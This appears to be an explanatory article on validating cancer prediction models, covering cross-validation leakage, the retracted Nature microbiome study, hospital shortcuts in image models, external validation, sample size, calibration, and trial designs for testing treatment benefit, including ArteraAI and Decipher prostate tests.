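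The last row of the table concerns who runs the test, so a team can combine it with any of the other rows. In the Duke group's 2007 test on European breast cancer patients, an outside tester would have withheld the outcomes from the group.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test patients or their outcomes reaches the predictor during development. Even a careful team can unknowingly cause it by doing two steps in the wrong order.

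Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, addressed this problem early in the history of gene signatures. In their simulation, a computer generated 20 profiles of 6,000 gene readings at random, all from the same distribution. The researchers called ten profiles "class 1" and the other ten "class 2". As the classes did not really differ, no predictor could do better than guess on new profiles, and an honest test should find about ten errors in 20. They repeated this with many data sets and estimated the error in three ways:

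| How they estimated the error | Result |
|---|---|
| Test on the same 20 profiles that built the predictor | No errors in 98.2% of data sets |
| Choose the genes using all 20 profiles, then cross-validate the later steps | No errors in 90.2% of data sets |
| Cross-validate every step, including the choice of genes | A median of 11 errors in 20 |

The method in the middle row is not a proper test, even though the program leaves out each profile before setting the weights. The genes were chosen because they happened to separate all 20 profiles, including the one left out, so they already agree with the label the program has to predict. Choosing the genes again each time, without the left-out profile, removes this advantage. Even then, individual data sets gave between 0 and 20 errors, so a good result from 20 patients proves little.

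The same mistake affects real data. Simon describes a breast cancer study that predicted which women would develop metastases within five years. Among the 44 women who stayed well, the signature misclassified 12 (27%) when the researchers chose the genes before cross-validating, and 18 (41%) when they included gene selection in the cross-validation. The study reported both figures, but the correct one, 41%, appeared only in supplementary material on a website and received less attention.

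Trying many methods and reporting the best cross-validated result also leaks information. To measure this effect, the researchers in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* shuffled the class labels in two real gene-activity data sets, so that the genes could no longer predict them. They then ran ten classification methods with various settings and numbers of genes, and recorded the lowest error rate. The lowest of many error rates tends to look better than chance, just as the best of many cutoffs does. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* covers the same problem. The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, in which an inner round chooses the settings using only the training patients, and an outer round scores the result on patients who had no influence on that choice.

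### The retracted microbiome study

In March 2020, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models could distinguish types of cancer using traces of microbial DNA and RNA (*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*). They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of sequenced tumours and normal tissue from 33 types of cancer. Most of the models were 95–100% accurate, and some needed only a blood sample.

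Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious of an earlier study because many of its models relied on organisms never found in people, including deep-sea species. They found that the original team had counted human DNA as microbial. Many draft bacterial genomes in public databases contain stray human sequences, so leftover human fragments from a tumour matched them. In one bladder tumour, the original team had counted 327,985 *Streptococcus* fragments, while Gihawi, Ge and colleagues found one.

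The other error was leakage. The team had normalised the counts to remove differences between laboratories, but this step introduced information about cancer type into the data. The clearest example is a shrimp virus called *Hepandensovirus*. Of the 17,625 samples, 17,624 contained no trace of it and one contained two fragments. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples from a rare adrenal cancer had the identical value 3.078874655, and only 77 samples from all other sources had a value that low. A program could therefore recognise the adrenal cancer almost perfectly from the normalised values for this virus, which were the most important feature in one of the models for that cancer.

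To see how large this effect was, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, so the counts could not distinguish one cancer type from another. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original team's code on 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90, so a typical model found 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly excluded 90% of the rest. For 14 of the 32 types, the models did at least as well as the published ones.

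The critics could not tell exactly where the normalisation went wrong, but thought its "supervised" design might be to blame. A supervised method uses the sample labels to remove differences between laboratories while keeping those between cancers. Splitting the samples into training and test sets afterwards does not help, because the method has already used the test samples' diagnoses to adjust their data. Testing on new patients would have exposed the fault, because the program would not have had the diagnoses it was supposed to predict. Developers can also check for this kind of label leakage by shuffling the labels in the raw data and rerunning every step. If the accuracy stays high, the processing is producing it.

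In February 2024 the original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, arguing that updated methods still found distinct signatures. After experts reviewed the criticisms and the reply, *Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), other papers had cited it 610 times by then, and it had been key to founding a company. According to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*, Steven Salzberg, the senior critic, later took part in a survey of 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types that found few links with microbes.

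More than a dozen other studies had reused the faulty data, including one that built models to predict patients' prognosis and response to drugs. After the *Nature* retraction, that study's researchers reprocessed the data with updated methods and could not reproduce their results. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew the paper in *Retraction Note*. None of the studies could expose an error in the data they all shared, even though they had seemed to support one another.

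### How image models learn the hospital

A neural network uses any pattern in the training images that helps to predict the outcome, whether or not it comes from the tumour. Pathology laboratories differ in their scanners, the thickness of their tissue slices and the strength of their dyes. CT scans differ in slice thickness, whether the patient received contrast dye, and the software that turns the raw signal into a picture. Hospitals also differ in their patients' outcomes, for example because one takes the most advanced cases. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore seem to predict relapse.

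Suppose that 120 of 200 patients relapse at hospital A and 40 of 200 at hospital B. A network has learned only to tell the two hospitals' scanners apart, so it gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low score. A random split puts patients from both hospitals in the test set, where the network's AUC is about 0.71. Within either hospital, all patients have the same score, so the AUC is 0.50.

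Splitting the data by hospital shows whether a predictor relies on differences between hospitals. Developers train on all hospitals but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until each hospital has served as the test. They should calculate the AUC within each hospital, because differences between hospitals can distort an AUC calculated from pooled scores. They also need to keep all of a patient's data in either the training set or the test set. Programs usually cut a digital slide into thousands of small tiles, and if developers split the tiles at random, they test the network on tiles from tumours it was trained on.

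Researchers can also train a separate model to guess the hospital from the same features. If it succeeds, the features contain information about the site, although this does not prove that the predictor uses it. Aldea and colleagues recommend experiments on the images. Covering the tumour should worsen the predictions more than covering the background. Blurring the image, changing the stain or adding a printed label should have little effect on them.

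A fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not prove that the network learned a shortcut, because the patients may differ as well as the scanners. Scanning the same slides on both machines separates the effect of the scanner from that of the patients, as in the repeat-scanning study of ArteraAI Breast.

### Results at new hospitals

The largest recent test of this kind concerns immunotherapy for advanced lung cancer. Immunotherapy helps the immune system attack a tumour, but PD-L1, the main marker used to decide who receives it, predicts the benefit poorly. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) reports on the I³LUNG project, which collected data on 2,396 patients from hospitals in Italy, Germany, Greece, Spain, Israel and the United States. The main analysis covered 2,075 patients. The researchers trained their models on 1,550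 patients from five of the hospitals and set aside 274 from the same five for testing. The sixth, the University of Chicago, supplied 251 patients for external validation.

The basic models used nine routine facts: sex, smoking, general fitness, PD-L1, two blood measurements, and whether the cancer had spread to the bones, liver or brain. The researchers built a conventional statistical version and a neural network, and applied both to Chicago without adjustment. The table gives the AUCs:

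| Outcome | Conventional model, same five hospitals | Conventional model, Chicago | Neural network, same five hospitals | Neural network, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at 24 months | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Alive at 6 months | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cancer shrank or stopped growing | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The conventional model's AUC for predicting tumour response in Chicago was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.62), so it may be no better than chance at this task. Its AUC fell by 0.14 for 24-month survival (range about 0.03 to 0.25, estimated from the published intervals) and by 0.16 for tumour response (about 0.07 to 0.25). These falls are unlikely to be due to chance, but its fall at six months could be, and the neural network's AUC did not fall at six months.

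By contrast, the C-index was stable, at 0.66 in the test set and 0.65 in Chicago. The C-index is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. A reader who saw only this measure would conclude that the model generalizes well, which is one reason to name the main measure in the analysis plan.

Prelaj and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences between the patients. Median survival was 22.2 months in Chicago and 12.5 months in the test set, and 59% of the Chicago patients were women, compared with 36% in the test set. Fitness is probably part of the explanation too. Doctors grade it from 0, for a fully active person, upwards. In the test set, 33% of patients had grade 0, compared with 2% in Chicago, where 78% had grade 1. Chicago's patients may have been less fit, or its doctors may grade more strictly. Either way, fitness grades could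 do little to rank the Chicago patients, because most had the same grade.

Adding images improved some models in cross-validation, but the gains did not appear consistently in the test set or in Chicago. For patients receiving immunotherapy as their first treatment, a model that combined the routine facts with CT scans and pathology slides reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.88 for 24-month survival, compared with 0.68 for the routine facts alone in the same patients. But the researchers chose each classifier by its cross-validated AUC, compared many combinations of data and patient groups, and did not correct the p-values for the number of comparisons. Only 400 patients had the routine facts and both kinds of image. The neural network gained nothing from the images even in cross-validation.

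The study states these limits, but its publicity does not. UChicago Medicine's *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.77 and 0.88 but omits the range of 0.55 to 0.72 at the university's own hospital.

In the same project, 20 doctors predicted whether the cancer would come under control in 100 of the patients, first without the basic model and then with it. Their sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.87 and their accuracy from 57% to 65%. However, the cancer came under control in 65 of the 100, so a doctor who predicted control for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. These figures imply that, even with the model, the doctors recognised only about a quarter of the patients whose cancer would progress. Lung cancer specialists accepted 72% of the model's wrong suggestions, and other doctors 64%. Eighty of the 100 patients came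 from the hospitals where the model had performed better, so the study gives little evidence of how the model would help at a new one.

Chicago was a separate hospital but not an outside tester, because it belonged to the project, entered data on the shared platform, and employs the senior researcher. The project has begun a "silent" test, in which doctors do not see the predictions, on more than 2,000 new patients. It also plans a randomised trial.

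Pathology predictors show similar falls. *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Immunotherapy Response* describes a predictor that Rakaee and colleagues built from slides of patients treated at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and tested on patients from Rome, Amsterdam and London. Prelaj and colleagues report that the study included 958 patients and that the AUC was 0.75 internally and 0.66 externally. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the predictor lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. LORIS, which uses six clinical and tumour measurements, did better, with an AUC of 0.74 for lung cancer in data sets that its developers had not used for training.

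In April 2026, MD Anderson announced in *AACR* (2026) that Path-IO, its own slide-based predictor, had outperformed the standard biomarker in lung cancer. The developers tested it on international cohorts and on patients from a phase III trial, but only retrospectively (The ASCO Post, *Metastatic NSCLC*, 2026).

### How many patients a validation needs

Aldea and colleagues ask developers to calculate the sample size in advance. Their example is a team that wants to estimate an AUC to within 0.05. With 2,750 patients, of whom 550 have the event, they give a 95% confidence interval of "±0.047". The standard formula, published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982, gives a different answer:

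SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (m × n)

SE is the standard error, A is the AUC, m is the number of patients with the event, and n is the number without it. Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) is the probability that two random patients with the event both score higher than a random patient without it. Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A) is the probability that a random patient with the event scores higher than two random patients without it.

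For an AUC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With m = 550 and n = 2,200, the numerator is 0.16 + 14.64 + 156.37 = 171.17 and the denominator is 1,210,000. The standard error is the square root of their ratio, 0.0119. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±0.023, so the interval runs from about 0.777 to 0.823, a full width of 0.047. The published figure appears to be this full width, mistakenly written with a "±". A different AUC would not explain it, because the margin never exceeds about ±0.027 with these sample sizes.

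The difference is expensive. A team that really needs ±0.05 at an AUC of 0.80 can manage with 600 patients and 120 events, less than a quarter of the number in the example. The table assumes that 20% of patients have the event:

| Patients | Events | Margin if the AUC is 0.70 | Margin if the AUC is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | ±0.087 | ±0.077 |
| 600 | 120 | ±0.056 | ±0.050 |
| 1,000 | 200 | ±0.044 | ±0.039 |
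| 2,750 | 550 | ±0.026 | ±0.023 |

The number of events limits how precisely a study can estimate the AUC. If only 50 of 2,750 patients had the event, the margin of error at an AUC of 0.80 would be ±0.074, hardly narrower than with 250 patients and the same 50 events. A developer of a test for early breast cancer, where relapses are rare, therefore needs long follow-up or a very large cohort.

Small pilot studies often produce impressive but imprecise figures. *Advances in Multi-Modal Biomarkers for Immunotherapy Response in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* mentions a first analysis of 63 patients in which a model predicted response with an AUC of 0.85. If half of them responded, which would make the confidence interval close to its narrowest, the formula gives a range of about 0.75 to 0.95. The full study, DEEP-Lung IV, includes more than 4,000 patients, enough to narrow that range considerably.

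If doctors may withhold chemotherapy from a low-risk group, a validation has to estimate that group's relapse rate as well as the AUC. Estimating a rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 456 patients in the low-risk group alone, all followed for the full period. A cohort large enough to estimate the AUC may therefore be too small to guide the decision about chemotherapy.

### Calibration and subgroups

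Aldea and colleagues ask for a plot of predicted against observed risk and for three numbers. The observed-to-expected ratio divides the events that happened by the events that the predictor forecast. The calibration intercept shows whether predictions are too low or too high on average. The calibration slope shows whether they are too extreme: it is 1 for a well-calibrated predictor and falls below 1 when high predictions are too high and low predictions too low, the typical result of overfitting. An invented validation of 600 patients shows why one number is not enough:

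| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Observed risk | Events forecast | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 10% | 18% | 20 | 36 |
| Middle | 200 | 30% | 30% | 60 | 60 |
| High | 200 | 60% | 45% | 120 | 90 |

The predictor forecast 200 events and 186 occurred, a ratio of 0.93, so the total was close, but the calibration slope is only about 0.5. Patients in the low-risk group have nearly twice the risk they were told, and they are the most likely to decline treatment because of the result.

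Developers can correct the predicted risks with data from the new hospital, for example by shifting them all up or down. This recalibration does not change how patients are ranked, so it cannot improve a poor AUC. It does change each patient's predicted risk, so the developers must lock the corrected version and test it on patients whose data were not used for the correction. In I³LUNG, median survival differed by almost ten months between the test set and the Chicago group, so risks that fit one group may not fit the other. Prelaj and colleagues want the next study to specify its calibration method in advance.

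A predictor can also perform well on average but fail in one group of patients. Prelaj and colleagues compared sensitivity between hospitals in their test set. For tumour response, the conventional model identified 96% of the responders at the Greek hospital and 63% at the Italian one. High sensitivity alone does not show that a model works, because a model that predicts response for everyone identifies every responder. The researchers therefore also compared false alarms and found no significant difference between hospitals.

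In Chicago, the C-index was 0.68 for Black patients and 0.63 for white patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. With 251 patients in total, this comparison could miss a large difference, so it does not show that the model works equally well for both groups. The sample-size table applies to each subgroup separately, so the researchers would need about 120 events among Black patients to estimate the AUC in that group to within 0.05. Most studies cannot do this for every group, but researchers can choose a few groups in advance, recruit more patients from them, and publish the number of events beside each result.

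Aldea and colleagues require tests across settings but only recommend checks for bias within a cohort. The two overlap in practice. If a hospital has few patients from a minority group, its data cannot show how the predictor performs for them, and adding a second hospital with the same population does not help.

### How often it happens

Aldea and colleagues reported that more than 40% of the AI devices the FDA had approved lacked clinical validation data in 2024. The figure is for AI devices in general, so the share for cancer predictors could be higher or lower. It also excludes the many published predictors that were abandoned before authorisation.

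Prelaj and colleagues discuss two earlier research models that combined several kinds of data to predict how lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. Neither study had a separate test set or an external cohort. One included 247 patients, with an AUC of 0.80, and the other 317, with an AUC of 0.81, but only about 80 patients in each had every kind of data. A review of AI predictors for immunotherapy, summarised in *AI biomarkers show promise for predicting cancer immunotherapy response* (2026), found their performance promising but variable across tumour types.

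Any count of externally validated predictors depends on the definition of external validation. I³LUNG qualifies if testing at a different hospital is enough, but arguably not under the strict wording of Aldea and colleagues, because Chicago used the project's own data platform. Who supplied the patients, who held the outcomes and whether the developers changed anything after locking the predictor are therefore more informative than the word "external" in a title.

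### When there is no second cohort

Researchers who study rare cancers object that they cannot meet these standards. A hospital may see five patients a year with a given rare cancer, and the developers may already have used every stored sample in the country. If journals and regulators insist on a second cohort, people with rare cancers may get no predictors.

The shortage of patients with rare cancers makes independent testing more necessary. A predictor built on 60 patients is far more likely to overfit than one built on 6,000, and cross-validation on 60 patients gives an unreliable estimate of its performance. A predictor developed for a common cancer also needs testing in the rare one. Aldea and colleagues say that developers should not apply a predictor to a cancer type that its validation did not include.

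Ten hospitals with 15 patients each can run the test that leaves out one hospital at a time, so that every patient gets a score from a model trained on patients from the other hospitals. If privacy rules prevent the hospitals from sharing records, the developers can send the locked program to each hospital and collect only the results. Using a few well-understood measurements instead of thousands of genes reduces overfitting. The team can also lock the predictor and score new patients as they arrive, without showing doctors the results. For tools meant for local use, where several retrospective studies may not be feasible, Aldea and colleagues accept limited prospective testing in the real clinical workflow before full deployment.

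Such a cohort will be small, so it can support only modest claims. With 150 patients and 30 events, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of ±0.10. That would show that the score predicts better than chance, and could justify a trial in which doctors use it. But 30 events are too few to establish how low the risk is in the low-risk group, so the result would not justify withholding an effective drug.

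## Showing that the predictor identifies who benefits from a treatment

Before using a predictor to decide whether to give a drug, researchers have to show that the drug's effect differs between patients with high and low scores. Ranking patients accurately is not enough, even if the predictor does so at every hospital that tries it. Researchers also cannot show a difference in the drug's effect from a cohort in which everyone received the drug, however large it is.

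### Why treated patients are not enough

Many predictors of response come from single-arm trials, in which every patient receives the new drug. If 50% of patients with high scores and 20% of those with low scores respond to an immunotherapy drug, chemotherapy might have produced responses in 45% and 15%. The drug would then add five percentage points in both groups, and the score would be only prognostic. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* raises this problem with studies of bladder cancer and calls for a randomised trial with a comparison arm that does not receive immunotherapy, scores from both arms and a formal test of the interaction between score and treatment.

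Chance has to decide who gets the drug, because doctors' choices distort the comparison, as they probably did in ArteraAI Breast's cohort.

### The interaction as a ratio of hazard ratios

In a randomised trial, researchers calculate the drug's hazard ratio (treated against untreated) separately for patients with high and low scores, then divide one by the other:

interaction ratio = hazard ratio in high scorers ÷ hazard ratio in low scorers

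An interaction ratio of 1 means that the drug cuts the risk by the same proportion in both groups. If the drug's hazard ratio is 0.54 in high scorers and 0.81 in low scorers, the interaction ratio is 0.67. The drug still helps low scorers in this example, so the interaction alone is no reason to withhold it from them. That decision depends on the size of their benefit and the drug's toxicity.

A common mistake is to compare the two groups' p-values instead. Suppose the drug's hazard ratio is 0.70 among high scorers, with 200 relapses and a p-value of 0.01, and 0.80 among low scorers, with 100 relapses and a p-value of 0.26. The interaction ratio is 0.88, with a p-value of 0.59, so the data give no reason to think that the effects differ. Comparing the two groups' p-values would suggest that the drug works only in high scorers, but the low scorers' p-value is higher partly because they had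 fewer relapses.

A meaningless score can often seem to predict who benefits from a treatment because the drug reaches significance in one subgroup but not the other. For example, if a drug has a true hazard ratio of 0.67 for everyone, and such a score divides the patients in a trial with 196 relapses into two equal halves, the drug has about a 51% chance of reaching significance in each half. The chance that it does so in exactly one half is therefore about 50%, so a researcher looking only at the subgroup p-values would wrongly conclude in about half of such trials that the score predicts who benefits.

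### What an interaction test costs

The formula that the earlier example analysis plan used to calculate the number of relapses for a prognostic claim also applies to a drug's overall effect. With 80% power, a trial needs 4 × 7.84 ÷ (ln 0.67)², or about 196 events, to detect a hazard ratio of 0.67, and about 782 to detect an interaction ratio of 0.67 with two equal groups.

The fourfold increase has two causes. Each score group contains only half of the events, which doubles the variance of its hazard ratio on the logarithmic scale. The interaction compares two such uncertain estimates, and their variances add up, which doubles it again. If one group is smaller, its hazard ratio becomes so uncertain that the total rises further:

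| Share of events in the smaller score group | Events needed to detect an interaction ratio of 0.67 |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 782 |
| 33% | About 880 |
| 20% | About 1,222 |
| 10% | About 2,173 |

Larger interactions need fewer events. A ratio of 0.50 needs about 261 with equal groups.

Companies and public funders usually plan trials to detect the drug's overall effect. A trial with 196 events has only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction ratio of 0.67, so a non-significant interaction test is weak evidence that the score does not predict who benefits. A significant result is likely to exaggerate the difference in benefit, because in a small trial only a large observed difference can reach significance.

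### Trial designs

*Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* describes three basic designs for new phase III trials. They answer different questions:

| Design | How it works | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker-stratified | Test everyone, then assign the drug or the control at random within each score group | Whether the drug's effect differs by score | Needs many patients |
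| Enrichment | Test everyone, but enrol only those with a positive result | Whether the drug works in positive patients | Shows nothing about negative patients |
| Test-guided strategy | Assign patients at random to treatment guided by the test or to treatment chosen another way | Whether using the test changes outcomes | Many patients get the same treatment in both arms |

The marker-stratified design produces four groups: marker-positive and marker-negative patients, each with and without the drug. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* found this design in 45 (45%) of the papers it reviewed. It recommends the design when there is good evidence that positive patients benefit more but no compelling evidence that negative patients do not benefit at all. Because the score does not decide anyone's treatment, researchers can use this design before they have validated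 the predictor.

An enrichment trial can be far smaller than a trial of all patients. Suppose a drug halves the risk in a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest. In a trial of all patients, the hazard ratio would be about 0.84, and detecting it would take about 1,045 events. A trial limited to the quarter who benefit would need 66. But the developers have to be right about who benefits. If the drug also works in patients the predictor labels negative, an enrichment trial will not show this, and those patients will not get the drug.

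The strategy design seems to come closest to answering the question doctors have, but it can miss a useful test or make a useless one appear to work. If the test recommends chemotherapy for 60% of patients and everyone in the comparison arm gets it, only 40% of patients are treated differently, so the trial needs many patients to detect a difference. A useless test can appear to work if it recommends the better drug for more patients than receive it in the comparison arm. Suppose 20% of patients relapse on drug B and 30% on drug A, whatever their test score. If the test recommends drug B for 80% of patients, 22% of patients in the test-guided arm relapse, compared with 25% in a comparison arm that assigns the drugs by coin toss. Giving everyone drug B would lower the relapse rate further, to 20%.

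Kunz, Jaki and Stallard (2018), in *An alternative method to analyse the biomarker‐strategy design*, examine the design with a randomised comparison arm. They show that researchers can resolve its known problems if the subgroup sizes meet a certain condition, and propose an analysis that tests the interaction directly.

BALANCE is an example of a stratified comparison. In this trial, men whose prostate cancer had returned after surgery all had radiotherapy and were randomly assigned to take either the hormone-blocking drug apalutamide or a placebo. According to ASTRO's *First-of-its-kind genomic test predicts benefit from hormone therapy added to radiation* (2025), men with a gene-activity subtype called luminal B had much lower risks of recurrence and metastasis with the drug. MLO's *Decipher biomarker predicts hormone therapy benefit in recurrent prostate cancer* reports that 70% of the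 other men did well with the drug and 71% with placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.95. The published 80% confidence interval is 0.65 to 1.41. The usual 95% interval would be about 0.53 to 1.72, so the trial has not ruled out a substantial benefit for these men.

The PREDICT-RT trial uses the Decipher score, which is based on the activity of 22 genes in the tumour, to decide which treatments to compare in men with high-risk prostate cancer. It reached its target of 2,478 men about two years early (NRG Oncology, 2025). Men with low scores receive either standard or reduced hormone therapy, and men with high scores receive either standard or intensified therapy. The trial can show whether each change is safe or useful in the group where it is tested, but not whether its effect would differ in the other group, because it is not tested there.

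### Stored samples from a finished trial

Researchers can apply a locked predictor to stored samples from a finished randomised trial instead of waiting for new patients. Statisticians call this a prospective-retrospective study because it applies a new plan to existing patients and outcomes. *Statistical challenges in the development and evaluation of marker-based clinical tests* explains that trial samples are better than those a hospital happens to have kept, because trial staff collect samples and follow patients in a more standard way.

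*Biomarker-Guided Repurposing of Chemotherapeutic Drugs for Cancer Therapy* lists the conditions for such a study:

- a well-designed randomised phase III trial;
- samples from a large majority of its patients;
- a hypothesis stated in advance;
- a predefined, standardised assay;
- a calculation of sample size and power before the analysis;
- ideally, evidence from two independent randomised trials.

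Sample coverage matters because small tumours leave less tissue to study, so the available samples may over-represent patients with larger tumours. Randomisation still protects the comparison between arms if staff stored tissue in the same way for both, but the result may not apply to patients without samples.

This design showed that KRAS mutations predict which patients with bowel cancer benefit from cetuximab. The drug blocks a growth signal at the surface of the cancer cells, but a mutated KRAS gene keeps the signal on further along the pathway. Karapetis and colleagues (2008) tested stored tumours from 394 of the 572 patients in a trial that had compared cetuximab with supportive care. The hazard ratio for death was 0.55 among patients with normal KRAS and 0.98 among those with a mutation, and the interaction between KRAS status and treatment was significant. Results were similar in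 other trials, and doctors stopped giving the drug to patients with KRAS mutations. A new trial would have taken years and exposed hundreds more patients to a drug that could not help them.

*Prediction of benefit from docetaxel chemotherapy for HR-positive breast cancer* shows how to keep a study of treatment benefit blind. The laboratory at MD Anderson measured a new gene index on RNA left over from the PACS-01 trial without knowing the samples' identities, treatments or outcomes. Statisticians from the French trial group Unicancer wrote the analysis plan and ran the analysis.

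### ArteraAI and hormone therapy for prostate cancer

Artera's prostate test is the best-documented example of software said to identify who benefits from a cancer treatment. Men with prostate cancer that has not spread often receive radiotherapy, and many also take testosterone-blocking drugs for about four months. This hormone therapy reduces the risk of metastasis, but it can cause hot flushes, sexual problems, weak bones and muscle loss. Most of these men would never develop metastases with radiotherapy alone.

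Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, built the predictor with slides and records from four completed randomised trials: RTOG 9202, 9413, 9910 and 0126. They first trained a neural network to describe tissue, using more than 2.5 million small image patches and no information on treatment or outcome. They then trained a second component on clinical data, image features and metastasis outcomes from 2,024 men. These men came only from RTOG 9910 and 0126, because the other two trials had enrolled mostly high-risk men.

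The second component produces a score called "delta", which estimates how much hormone therapy would reduce a man's risk of metastasis. The developers set the cutoff at the 67th percentile, partly because it gave the largest difference in treatment effect between men above and below it in their tuning data. They fixed the cutoff before the validation.

In the training data, all the men in RTOG 9910 had hormone therapy and none in RTOG 0126 did, so the network learned the apparent effect of hormone therapy by comparing men from two different trials. Any difference between the trials, such as the radiation dose or the preparation of the slides, could have been mistaken for a treatment effect. The validation avoided this problem because it used a single trial that randomly assigned men to receive hormone therapy or not.

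That trial was RTOG 9408, in which men received radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Usable slides were available for 1,594 of the 1,974 men (81%), with a median follow-up of 14.9 years. The locked model classified 543 men (34%) as positive, meaning likely to benefit, and 1,051 as negative. The table gives the results at 15 years, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Positive (543 men) | Negative (1,051 men) |
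|---|---|---|
| Metastasis, radiotherapy alone | 14.4% | 7.4% |
| Metastasis, with hormone therapy | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Hazard ratio for metastasis | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |
| Death from prostate cancer, radiotherapy alone | 12.7% | 6.5% |
| Death from prostate cancer, with hormone therapy | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Hazard ratio for death from prostate cancer | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.57) | 0.74 (0.45 to 1.22) |

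Hormone therapy prevented about one metastasis for every ten men treated who had a positive predictor result, and one for every 200 with a negative result. The interaction ratio for metastasis is 0.34 ÷ 0.92, or 0.37. The published intervals imply that this ratio has a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.78 and a p-value of about 0.01. For death from prostate cancer, the ratio is 0.38, with a p-value of about 0.03.

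The score's link with prognosis depends on the treatment. Among men who had radiotherapy alone, those with a positive score had 1.93 times the metastasis hazard of those with a negative score. Among men who also had hormone therapy, the hazard ratio was 0.72, and the difference between positive and negative men was not significant. Dividing 0.72 by 1.93 gives the same interaction ratio of 0.37. A treatment-predictive marker must be prognostic under at least one of the two treatments (*Group testing can improve the cost-efficiency of prospective-retrospective biomarker studies*).

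This is much stronger evidence than most predictors have, but it has several limits.

The interaction is uncertain and may be smaller than it looks. The intervals imply that only about 120 men developed metastases. With so few events, the study had 80% power to detect only interaction ratios of about 0.35 or below, and an 18% chance of detecting a ratio of 0.67.

The result for predictor-negative men does not rule out a benefit. Hormone therapy reduced their risk of metastasis by 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from a 2.8-point increase to a 3.7-point reduction. Spratt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most men at intermediate risk did not benefit. In its sample report, Artera tells negative patients that they "will likely not benefit". It would be more accurate to say that any benefit is probably small.

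The interaction was not significant for survival without metastasis (p = 0.31) or overall survival (p = 0.23). The researchers reasonably explained that 78% of the deaths were not from prostate cancer, so deaths that hormone therapy could not prevent obscured the difference. But the trial does not show that men live longer when the test guides their treatment.

The two "independent biostatisticians" who ran the validation were employees of Artera, which helped pay for the study. Although they were separate from the model's development, their employment meant they were not honest brokers in the sense that McShane and colleagues recommend.

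RTOG 9408 had also been used before. A 2022 conference abstract by Spratt, Sun and colleagues, *An AI-derived digital pathology-based biomarker to predict the benefit of androgen deprivation*, reported an interaction p-value of 0.0021 in 1,719 men from the trial, of whom 673 were positive and 1,046 negative. The 2023 paper covered 125 fewer men but had five more negative ones, and it described a smaller training set for the outcome model. The model or its cutoff had apparently changed, so the team tested a new version on a trial in which it already knew how an earlier version had performed. The two results are similar, so the change is unlikely to have created the finding, but the second test was not on untouched patients.

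RTOG 9408 began in the 1990s, and its radiation doses were lower than today's. A third of the men with slides had low-risk cancer, for which doctors now seldom give hormone therapy. About 19% of the men were Black, a higher share than among American men diagnosed with localised disease, but there were too few of them to show whether the predictor works equally well for Black men. The trial records also lacked details that doctors now use to classify intermediate-risk cancers as favourable or unfavourable, so the researchers could not check whether the software adds anything to that classification.

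A second predictor from the same group addresses how long high-risk men should take hormone therapy. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, trained it on six trials and validated it on RTOG 9202, where 1,192 men had received either four or 28 months of treatment. The longer course reduced metastases from 26% to 17% overall, and they concluded that about a third of the men could safely skip the extra 24 months. RTOG 9202 had earlier supplied images for the short-course predictor. Few randomised trials have both stored slides and long follow-up, and a trial used for training can't later serve as an untouched test.

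### Decipher in RTOG 0815

RTOG 0815 addressed the same question as RTOG 9408 at modern radiation doses, comparing dose-escalated radiotherapy with and without short-term hormone therapy in men with intermediate-risk cancer. NRG Oncology (2026) scheduled the trial's long-term results for a conference in September 2026. Days later, The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026) reported that a retrospective analysis of the trial found that the Decipher score identifies the men more likely to benefit from hormone therapy. The article described the evidence as "Level 1B", both prognostic and predictive.

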